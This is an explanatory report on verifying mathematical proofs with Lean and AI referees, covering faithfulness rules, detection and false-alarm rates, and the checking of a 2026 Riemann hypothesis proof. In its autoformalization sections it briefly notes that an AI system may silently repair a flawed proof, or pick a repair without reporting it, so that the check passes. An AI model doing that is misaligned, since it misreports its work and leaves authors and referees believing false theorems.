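*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-checking system built for undergraduates who don't know Lean. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. The system divides it into small steps, translates them into Lean, and translates the results back into ordinary language. The student can click on a step to see how the system interpreted it. A verified claim gets a green mark, and a claim that fails gets a yellow one with an explanation.

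Autoformalization usually aims to produce any code that compiles, which would defeat the purpose of checking a student's proof. If the system silently repaired a flawed argument, the student would see a green mark and never learn that their reasoning was wrong. Authors and referees who use formalization to check a written proof also need a system that doesn't silently repair errors. LeanSide's users can spot a misreading by comparing the system's interpretation with the written proof, which is easiest if they wrote the proof themselves.

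#### Euclid, sentence by sentence

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules and tests them on the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. One theorem in these books is that if a triangle has two equal angles, the sides opposite them are equal. Euclid supposes that one side is longer and cuts off a part of it equal to the shorter side. This gives a smaller triangle that would have to equal the whole, which is absurd. A Lean proof can instead compare the triangle with its mirror image, which is valid and much shorter but checks none of Euclid's steps.

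Their system, Pistis, requires five things of a faithful formal proof:

1. The pieces into which it divides the written proof add up to the complete text, in order.
2. Each piece makes a single claim.
3. The formal version of each claim, and of its assumptions, has the same meaning as the original.
4. The formal claims come in the same order as the written ones.
5. If a piece cites an earlier theorem, that theorem appears in the formal proof before the claim it supports.

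A program can check the order, the citations, and whether any text is missing. Human experts have to judge whether each piece makes one claim and whether its formal version has the right meaning. Pistis then fills in the smaller steps between the claims. If it can't complete a step, it looks for a counterexample or tries to prove the opposite.

In this way the system found at least 52 gaps in the 92 proofs, including two wrong citations in the translation of Euclid that the researchers used. An ordinary prover could have proved each theorem differently, without revealing these problems.

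The five rules don't guarantee that two proofs match perfectly, and Mao and colleagues argue that nothing could guarantee this. A formal proof has to fill the gaps in the written one, so it always contains something the author did not write. Euclid's proofs are also short and elementary, and dividing a 100-page analysis paper into single claims would take the experts far longer.

#### Letting the author choose the repair

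*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that lets a paper's author decide what should replace a false theorem. The tool reads the paper's source, looks for ambiguous or false statements and proposes repairs. It then formalizes each statement and links the code to the corresponding place in the paper. The author sees the original text in red and the proposed text in blue, and must approve any repair that would substantially change a main result.

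The tool's developers tried it on three of their own papers. They had to revise five of seven results in one and 15 of 29 in another. One of the faulty results was a formula for the effect of a treatment on extreme events. The tool constructed a case where the formula gives 3/2 but the true effect is 3/4. The proof had assumed a stronger form of independence between the choice of treatment and the outcome than the paper stated.

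The authors kept the formula and added the missing assumptions, which made the theorem weaker but true. They could also have looked for a different formula that holds without them. An AI system that only had to produce valid Lean code could have made either choice without reporting it, and the false theorem would have stayed in the paper.

*PaperFormalizer* works best when the author knows which part of a result matters most. The person who posts an AI-written paper may have no view on this, and a mathematician who hopes to use the result may be better able to choose that part.

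## Can AI referees check written proofs reliably?

An author or editor can give a paper to a language model and ask what is wrong with it, instead of translating it into Lean. An AI referee reads the written argument itself, which a formal proof can leave unchecked, and it works even in fields that Mathlib barely covers. In a November 2026 test on real preprints, the best model found about three-quarters of the known errors and nearly all the serious ones. But no kernel checks the model's verdict, so a clean report makes an error less likely without ruling it out, and a reported error may not be real.

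### Splitting a proof into small claims

The simplest AI referee reads the whole paper at once. It has to track every definition and assumption over many pages, and language models tend to do worse as texts get longer. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) propose first splitting the proof into small claims. Each claim comes with its assumptions and its own proof, as a lemma does in Lean, but is written in ordinary language and checked by a model.

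For example, the faulty proof about even numbers that uses *k* for both numbers could become two claims:

| | Assumptions | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | *a* and *b* are even | *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*k* for some whole number *k* | Definition of "even" |
| Claim 2 | *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*k* | *a* + *b* is even | *a* + *b* = 4*k* = 2(2*k*) |

The second claim is correct, but the first is false, for example when *a* is 2 and *b* is 4. The error is much easier to see once the claim stands alone.

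The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as claims and records which claims rely on which others. It can then compare the result with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each claim separately. It sees the claim, its assumptions, its proof and the claims it relies on, which it takes as true because it checks them too.
3. The model goes through all the objections and decides which ones count. An author who is about to publish may want to hear about every typo, but someone who only wants to know whether the proof works does not.
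4. The system repeats the process several times and passes the proof only if no run finds an error. More runs catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

In one test, the method caught a mistake in a proposed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution had shown that a set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The model checked the lemma alongside the earlier result and found that the result was too weak to justify this step.

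The rewriting is a weak point, because the model may misread the proof or repair it without saying so, just as in autoformalization.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs from the second round of First Proof, in which expert graders had described 24 errors. A single run with GPT-5.5 found 66 percent of the errors, compared with 54 percent when the same model read each proof whole. The share of objections that were right was about the same, at 77 percent with the method and 76 percent without it. These results come from a small sample.

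Full research papers were harder to check. The researchers collected 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later corrected an error. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the method still missed about 40 percent of the known errors after eight runs.

### How many errors the best models find

A year earlier, AI referees missed most errors in one test. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models plant an error in each of 713 copies of refereed machine-learning papers, changing the text so that a central claim no longer held. They asked five models, including the two that had planted the errors, to list the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, but its top ten passages included the planted error in only 39.1 percent of cases, and its top three in 19.2 percent.

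Planted errors can differ from the ones people make. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces MathErrataBench, a test that instead relies mainly on corrections that authors made to their own preprints. It has 717 known issues in 200 papers, mostly in numerical analysis. An issue counts as serious if it can't be fully repaired without an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result. The table shows the three best closed models and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

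| Model | Share of all issues found | Share of the 47 serious issues found | Papers in which it found every issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |

The jump from 39 to 77 percent somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the two tests used different kinds of papers and errors, and MathErrataBench lets models raise any number of objections. GPT-6 Astra raised about 15 per paper, while the other models raised between 2 and 7. Astra found 555 known issues in the 200 papers, or fewer than three per paper, so roughly 12 of its 15 objections matched no known issue. Some of these may have been real errors that the authors never noticed. The test doesn't penalize extra objections, so it can't show how many were false.

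It also shows that models tend to miss the same issues. All 11 models missed the same 72 of the 717 issues. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all 11 would have been less than one.

The models had particular trouble finding sentences that claim more than the paper proves, a task Lean can't do at all. In one paper, the text says that a method converges faster than linearly, but the analysis proves only linear convergence. The average model found 35 percent of such overclaims in the text, compared with 50 percent of the issues in theorems and other formal results.

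### False alarms

Researchers also have to test AI referees on papers without known errors to measure false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They gave 12 AI systems both the altered and the original papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 76 percent of the planted mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers and 91 percent in the machine-learning papers.

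For most of the systems, fewer than 10 percent of all objections to the original papers were clearly false. But mathematical objections were false much more often. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. These figures are uncertain because the false objections were identified by AI models and computer algebra, not by people.

The instructions also matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 found 44 percent of the errors planted in the machine-learning papers when the researchers asked only for a referee report, and 72 percent when they gave it detailed instructions. A statement that "AI found no errors" therefore means little unless the author says which model they used and what they asked it to do.

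A comparison that seems sensible can lead an AI judge to raise false alarms. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge compared AI-written proofs of a statement about square numbers with a longer human proof that also covered cubes. The judge objected that the AI-written proofs left out the cubes, although the statement did not include them. Across the study, experts confirmed 26 of the judge's 29 objections and rejected three.

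Requiring evidence that a person can check quickly can limit false alarms. *PaperFormalizer* reports a theorem as false only if it has found a counterexample. But this does not help with a wrong proof of a true theorem.

Another way is to have a second model check each objection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called OSVerify that does this. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in successively smaller parts of it. A second step then takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or bad enough to invalidate the proof. This works better because judging a specific objection is easier than finding one.

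Nie and colleagues used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate checking proofs of problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. On research-level proofs from First Proof, the system caught 58 percent of the wrong proofs when it was allowed to reject at most 5 percent of the correct ones. Training the second step further raised this to 62 percent. When the same model was instead asked for a verdict 16 times and the votes were counted, it caught only 36 percent.

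### One wrong paper in a hundred

Kontorovich describes an imaginary AI system that writes 100 research papers a day. Of these, 99 are correct and one contains an error, but nobody knows which. He would not rely on such a system, because he would have to spend every day reading papers, nearly all of them correct, and might still miss the error. Even if the system were 99.999 percent accurate, he could not build on a theorem without checking it.

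One objection is that the published literature may be wrong more often than that, and mathematicians still use it. Kontorovich replies that readers can judge human work by the quality of the writing and by whether the claims seem plausible. When one AI system writes every paper, readers can no longer use these clues to tell good papers from bad ones.

An AI referee could provide a new clue, and Bayes' rule shows how much it would be worth. Let *e* be the share of papers that are wrong, *d* the chance that the referee raises an alarm about a wrong paper, and *a* the chance that it raises one about a correct paper. Then the chance that a paper is wrong is

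- after an alarm: *ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*a*)
- after a clean report: *e*(1 − *d*) / (*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

Kontorovich's example sets *e* at 1 percent. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports a small test that lets us estimate the other two rates. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a high severity score to 12 of 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw, and to 2 of 13 that they had described as correct. That makes *d* about 71 percent and *a* about 15 percent.

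In 100 days, Kontorovich's system would write 10,000 papers, 100 of them wrong. The AI referee would flag 71 of the wrong papers and about 1,523 correct ones, so only about 4 percent of the flagged papers would be wrong. Of the 8,406 papers it passed, 29, or about 0.3 percent, would be wrong.

The table repeats the calculation with other rates, always assuming that 1 percent of papers are wrong. Applying rates from these tests to Kontorovich's papers is also an assumption.

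| Detection rate (*d*) | False-alarm rate (*a*) | Source of the rates | Chance of an error after an alarm | Chance of an error after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 15% | *SnapJudge* | 4.4% | 0.35% |
| 62% | 5% | Nie and colleagues, with a weak model | 11% | 0.40% |
| 90% | 5% | Assumed | 15% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 1% | Assumed | 50% | 0.01% |

Even for the excellent referee in the last row, about half of the alarms would be false, because there are 99 correct papers for every wrong one.

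This is still a big help to someone who has to find the errors. At the rates in the first row, they would read 16 papers a day instead of 100 and catch 71 percent of the wrong ones, if they recognized every justified alarm. Kontorovich's main point still holds, though, because nobody could be sure of any single paper. The risk also grows with the number of papers a theorem relies on. If it relies on 20 papers with clean reports, and each independently has a 0.35 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is nearly 7 percent, compared with 18 percent without the AI referee.

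A clean report is much weaker evidence when most proofs are wrong, as when an AI system makes many attempts at a hard problem. If only one proof in ten is correct and the rates in the second row apply, a person would have to read an average of between four and five proofs with clean reports to find a correct one, compared with ten proofs without the AI referee.

### When AI writes the proof and checks it

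The calculation assumes a single report. Extra reports, like extra kernels, help little if they miss the same errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify then found one. If each round had an independent 50 percent chance of catching the error, an assumed figure, all 12 would miss it only once in 4,096 cases.

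The same source describes a manuscript about two ways of building a basis, a set of algebraic building blocks. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no further errors. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. A model that writes a false step because it looks plausible may well accept it for the same reason when reviewing the proof.

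OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The main conclusions still held after the corrections. These examples suggest that checking with a different method can help more than repeating the same one. They show little about how often OSVerify misses errors, because it succeeded in all of them.

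An AI referee's verdict is also hard for anyone else to verify. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a compromise for statistics papers. Its AI agents check a paper's proofs and produce Lean files for their verdicts, which anyone can rebuild without a language model. The developers also asked Claude Opus 5.5 directly to check three research papers in Lean. Both approaches found the known error in each paper. KAPPA costs more because several agents go over every statement and finding, but other people can check its conclusions.

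### How authors and journals use AI referees

AI referees are attractive mainly because they save expert time. lennxa's *AI Checks Papers for Errors* quotes Elizabeth Gibney's report in *Nature* that two early tools cost between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper. At three dollars each, screening OpenAI's 722 papers would cost about $2,200, whereas one person would need three to four years to referee them. People can work faster than journals usually do. First Proof's paid graders finished the second round in two days, but organizer Lauren Williams told *Scientific American* that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

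Authors have quickly taken up AI referees. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. In his chart, 5.95 percent of 656 arXiv papers from before August 2026 had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Among 137 papers from August and September, two (1.46 percent) had one, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate.

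Checking papers with AI before posting them could explain the drop, though the two groups may also differ in other ways. The chart covers only errors exposed by counterexamples, so it leaves out wrong proofs of true theorems.

Some authors use AI to check their proofs as they write. *Entropic rates from eigenfunction structure for ×2 ×3* (2026) explains that its authors wrote the manuscript line by line to verify it themselves, and had Claude check it again after every line. They also used Claude to rule out wrong ideas early. An imperfect checker works well here because the authors understand the argument and can quickly dismiss false alarms.

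Publishers mostly use AI for checks other than verifying proofs. According to the Alignment journal's development blog, Springer Nature ran its editor tool on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025. The tool looks for problems such as missing ethics declarations and data-availability statements. Springer Nature's *Harnessing AI to power research integrity* describes it as a way to stop unsuitable submissions before they reach reviewers. Such checks save editors time but don't show whether a proof is right. AAAI, a large AI research conference, went further in 2026 by adding AI-written reviews to the human ones.

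A mathematics journal could send an AI report to its human referee, who could start with the steps flagged in it. But a busy referee might then skip the rest, including errors that the model and the author both missed. Knowing how the author used AI would help the referee. The London Mathematical Society requires authors to declare any use of AI, including to construct or verify proofs. If the same model wrote a proof and checked it, the referee has good reason to read the whole argument closely.

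## How was the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked?

Dozens of volunteers compiled the proof's code, checked it with several proof checkers and compared its main theorem with a trusted formal statement. Most of this took less than a day, although nobody understood the proof.

The zeta function is ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers *s* = *a* + *bi* except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that *a* is ½ wherever this function equals zero, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

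The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. If the hypothesis holds, the number of primes up to *x* stays within roughly √*x* of its expected value. For primes up to a trillion, the difference would be at most about a million.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude in under six weeks. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

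Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no full written proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, counts 175,187 files in the archive, with about 17 million lines, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no code comments. Maier adds that Alpöge openly says he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and that he had a written version of more than 250,000 pages but chose not to publish it. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) reports that Alpöge later called the page count a joke.

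Referees had no paper to read, and the code was too long to read instead. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that one person would need more than 13 years of working days just to read it at normal speed.

The table shows what happened next, including the release of a rival proof written without AI.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 20, by 17:19 | Alpöge's proof is public |
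| November 20, 18:18 | Ravi Vakil posts Alessandro Masullo's 940-page manuscript |
| November 20, by 23:51 | Two kernels have accepted Alpöge's proof |
| November 21, about 02:00 | Vakil notes that readers have reported problems in Masullo's manuscript |
| November 21, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify Alpöge's proof |
| November 25 | Anthropic staff post a much shorter Lean proof |
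| November 26 | Six kernels accept the shorter proof |

### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answer the four questions that Buzzard had posed on November 12.

The first is whether the formal statement is right. Nobody had to write a new one, because Mathlib already contained this definition:

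```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here `ℂ` is the set of complex numbers and `s.re` is the number *a* in *s* = *a* + *bi*. The second line assumes that ζ(*s*) is zero. The third excludes the trivial zeros, since −2(*n* + 1) is −2, −4, −6, … for *n* = 0, 1, 2, …. It also excludes *s* = 1. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ a value at 1 even though the usual function is undefined there.

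The definition comes from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. A journal accepted their paper in June 2025, more than a year before Alpöge had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make it easier to prove. Experts in Lean and in number theory had also vetted it.

Dozens of people reported that the code compiled, and their computers all produced the same exported proof. Outside checkers examine the export rather than the original code, so if the exports had differed, one volunteer's check might not have applied to another's copy.

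To check whether the code proves the right theorem, volunteers put Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that uses nothing from Alpöge's archive. Comparator and a similar tool built into con-leche both confirmed that his theorem matches that statement exactly. Maier reports that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof is byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had changed the definition of ζ.

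The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. The kernel accepted the proof, and so did several independent checkers written in different programming languages, including con-leche and con-ron.

A further test came from Robin's inequality, which is true exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is. It says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of *n*'s divisors is less than

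*e*^γ × *n* × log log *n*,

where *e*^γ is about 1.781. For *n* = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,900. According to Maier, volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an older formal proof to get this inequality, and the result passed a full comparator run. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function at all, so a reader can understand it without trusting Mathlib's definition of ζ.

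#### Checks that took longer

The certification came before all the planned checks had finished. Lean's kernel had already accepted the files one by one, but on the morning of November 22 it was still checking the complete export, according to Maier. The official comparator run had not finished its kernel stage either, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. Four other kernels had accepted the whole proof by then, so there was little reason to expect a different result.

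No checker rejected the proof, but the volunteers ran into some technical problems. Some checkers that came with a newer version of Lean could not read the export from the older version, and one file compiled slightly differently each time, though this did not affect the proof.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo documents his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Working from Alpöge's archive, he found that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file again, and the independent kernel nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main theorems rely. He finished these checks by November 21.

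Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks. Claude had also written the proof, but Lean's kernel and nanoda determined whether the proof passed. Rubinstein published his scripts and a log, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude.

### The generalized hypothesis

Alpöge's code contains four more theorems, which extend the result to Dirichlet *L*-functions. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that such a function multiplies each term of the zeta function by a weight that depends on a remainder. If the weights depend on the remainder after division by 4, for instance, one of these functions is

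*L*(*s*) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The generalized hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of all these functions also have *a* = ½. It implies that primes are spread evenly among the possible remainders, such as 1 and 3 when dividing by 4.

As of November 26, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified only the Riemann hypothesis itself. Rubinstein's checks covered all five theorems, so the other four have valid formal proofs too. To check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers could compare it with a definition that experts had vetted long before, but the generalized version required someone to read new statements and decide whether they were right.

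Such a statement would be easy to get wrong. For example, the function whose weights are 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ) × ζ(*s*), and the first factor is zero at about *s* = 9.06*i*, where *a* is 0. An author who copied Mathlib's definition and only replaced ζ with *L* would therefore get a false statement, which nobody could prove. If the author then excluded too many functions to avoid such zeros, the theorem would be true but weaker than intended.

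Rubinstein shows the five theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they express the two hypotheses. Mathlib already has a theory of Dirichlet *L*-functions, thanks to Loeffler and Stoll, so other experts shouldn't need long to confirm his reading. The theorems do not cover the wider families of *L*-functions that some mathematicians include in the generalized hypothesis.

### Masullo's 940-page manuscript

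About an hour after Alpöge's proof became widely known, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a different one on his blog. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), he wrote that Alessandro Masullo had a proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis, "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil thought it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to more experts before announcing it.

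Masullo had worked on the proof for 12 years and aimed to cover a wider range of functions than Alpöge. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) describes his approach. André Weil's classical formula has a sum over primes on one side and a sum over zeros on the other. In 1998 Alain Connes turned it into a trace formula, which treats the two sides as two ways to add up the diagonal of an infinite matrix, but it worked for only finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tries to extend it to all primes. He then measures the size of functions so coarsely that only zeros in a narrow band around the line *a* = ½ contribute to the formula. If he can make the band as narrow as he likes, all the zeros must be on the line.

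About eight hours after the first post, Vakil added that several people had told him about problems they found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). 财联社, citing a summary by the mathematician John Baez, lists the main problems: an important calculation may be wrong, another step does not follow, and the part that should establish the final conclusion contains only placeholder text.

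Some of the problems that AI found in eight hours were no surprise to the people involved. According to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), Masullo and Conrad already knew that the manuscript had gaps. Anyone who reached the placeholder text could also see that something was missing. The suspected miscalculation is a better test of the AI models, but a person still needs to confirm any error they report. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doubts that the proof will work but does not take AI reports of "serious" errors at face value, because ChatGPT often describes easily fixed mistakes as serious.

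Conrad said that the manuscript was undergoing major revision as of November 25. Masullo had said that it was not ready to submit or circulate and that he knew it contained many errors, though he considered the mathematics finished and only the writing left to do. According to IANS (2026), Vakil told readers that the reported problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. The proof is therefore neither established nor refuted, and experts may need months to decide whether its main idea works.

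Masullo's draft would have failed a Lean check immediately, since Lean doesn't accept placeholder text as a proof. The two cases show how hard it is to judge an unfinished written proof, because readers first have to work out whether each gap is a mistake or a missing explanation. They don't show that Lean judges finished written proofs faster than referees do, since Masullo's draft was unfinished.

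### Toward a proof people can read

On the day of the announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Euler result had a readable paper, and the Navier–Stokes result had a paper that still needed work. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean, and Tao expected digesting it to take some time.

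Volunteers have since mapped its overall structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides it into 14 parts. The argument adds up primes and their powers with certain weights and subtracts the expected total. The hard part is to show that certain combinations of these differences stay below

*x*^(½ + 9*ε*)

for every *x* from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), where *ε* can be as small as one likes and there are suitable values of *Y* beyond any limit.

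A zero with *a* greater than ½ would make the differences swing by roughly *x*ᵃ. If *a* were 0.6, the swing would be about 10¹² at *x* = 10²⁰, while √*x* is only 10¹⁰. The swing would eventually exceed the bound, so there can be no such zero. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs any nontrivial zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

The guide's developers checked these final steps separately in Lean, assuming the bound. To prove the bound, Alpöge and Claude use chains of about √*x* theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Maier traces the idea to Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar theorem about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov used polynomials with zeros repeated many times. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros, and the chains of theta lifts imitate them.

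#### Rubinstein's draft

Rubinstein posted a 164-page explanation of the proof on November 21 and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It covers only the zeta function. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. He proves the two estimates from published theorems, but reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which he fully proves.

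These gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem, since the Lean code proves the inequality without assuming anything. But a referee could not yet accept the draft as a written proof. It shows how the parts fit together, but a mathematician who wants to know why the thirteen hypotheses hold has to read the code or wait for a later version.

#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten Lean proof they had made with Claude. Rubinstein reports that it proves exactly the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A second edition, meant to be more readable, has about 300,000 lines. At the reading speed Cutts assumes, a person could read the first edition in about 16 working days and the second in about three months, though understanding them would take longer.

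The short edition is also much easier to check. On November 26, Rubinstein ran comparator with the `--paranoid` setting. After five hours, it had confirmed that the five theorems match the separately stored statements, and all six kernels had accepted the proof. His university's computers did not allow the sandbox that comparator normally uses, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result using the sandbox. Since the new proof establishes the same theorems, doubts about the unfinished checks of the original now hardly matter.

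#### An extension nine days later

On November 29, the startup Axiom Math extended the method to other zeta functions in a paper, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026). These functions do for larger number systems what the zeta function does for the whole numbers. One such system is the set of numbers *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are fractions.

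Axiom's paper relies on three published results and formalizes only the steps from those results to the new theorems, so anyone who cites the theorems also has to trust the earlier papers. Alpöge's proof does not depend on them. The paper is good evidence that the method can be adapted, but weaker evidence that any person understands it, because Axiom is an AI company and lists itself as the author.

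As of November 25, no journal's referees had accepted either Alpöge's proof or Masullo's. 财联社 notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if a journal published a readable version immediately, the prize would come more than two years after the Lean community's verdict.

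### Why other proofs may take longer

Alpöge's proof had a verdict within a day, but Masullo's manuscript still had none after a specialist had spent months reading it. Both received enormous attention on the same day, so attention alone can't explain the difference. Alpöge had released a complete formal proof, so volunteers could check whether it was valid without understanding any of it.

But few results are this easy to state formally. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines in Lean, and experts had agreed on those lines before anyone needed them. The communities' certification still did not include the generalized hypothesis after five days, even though it takes only slightly more to state. Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires thousands of lines of definitions, which people must read without any help from faster computers.

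The attention also helped by drawing dozens of people to compile the code, some with access to university servers that could handle 17 million lines. One person with such a server could have run the essential checks, so a single volunteer could check an obscure theorem if they cared enough to spend the time. They would also need a formal proof, which most of OpenAI's October results lacked, according to Quanta Magazine.

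## Is a correct proof that nobody understands enough?

A correct proof is enough for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn new methods and to find out why theorems hold, which they can't do with a proof they don't understand. Few people in the 2026 debate deny either point, but participants disagree about what mathematicians should want from a proof and how much work remains for referees once a computer has checked it.

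### The social-process argument

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after it survives a social process in which readers criticize its proof, simplify it, generalize it and borrow its ideas. They were arguing against attempts to prove computer programs correct by machine. They thought nobody would read such proofs, so this process would never start.

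DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to OpenAI's October release. They call the release "industrial pollution" because AI has made proofs almost effortless to write, while mathematicians have no more time to read them than before. They also criticize machine-checked proofs on grounds of specification, regress and utility.

The specification problem is whether a formal statement matches what people mean by the theorem. Euler's formula is an example. The problem is serious for theorems that need thousands of lines of new definitions, but it hardly affects the Riemann hypothesis.

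They use "regress" to mean that a checker is also software, so someone has to check the checker. They cite Ken Thompson, who pointed out in 1984 that reading a program's code can't show that the program is safe, because someone may have tampered with the compiler that translates it. They also warn that a false theorem in a shared library may go unnoticed if nobody reads the library.

The general point is right, but some of their evidence does not support it. They say that readers must trust the language model that found the argument, but the kernel checks a proof the same way whatever its source. They mention OpenAI's withdrawn papers, none of which had any Lean code. They also say that the outside checker nanoda failed to stop the Collatz "disproof" because of shared blind spots, although nanoda had a different bug from Lean's.

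DeMillo and Lipton's argument about utility is harder to answer, because it applies even if the statement is right and the checker is perfect. They ask what use it is to know that a proof exists if nobody can read it. They write that a machine-verified proof transmits only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified".

People learn even less from the verdict if they already believe the theorem. Learning that an event with probability *p* has happened provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. Buzzard was 99.9 percent sure of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before Claude formalized it, so the successful check gave him about 0.0014 bits. If he had been 50 percent sure, it would have given him one bit.

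But knowing only that a statement is true can be very useful. Mathematicians have published many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Anyone who wants to use one of these theorems can combine it with the new proof of the hypothesis in a single step, as volunteers did to get Robin's inequality. This makes it unnecessary to go through the literature systematically removing such conditions, which DeMillo and Lipton object that nobody does.

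A formal proof also contains more than a verdict, since people have already extracted an outline of the Riemann proof from its code.

#### Can people learn from an AI-written proof?

DeMillo and Lipton say an AI-written paper has effectively zero utility if a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking from it. OpenAI's August construction of a non-sofic group shows that some of these papers are more useful than that. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, lists a follow-up paper by Francesco Fournier-Facio dated August 14, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and another by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom dated August 20. By the end of October, K. Ersoy had a paper on non-sofic groups whose proper subgroups are all sofic.

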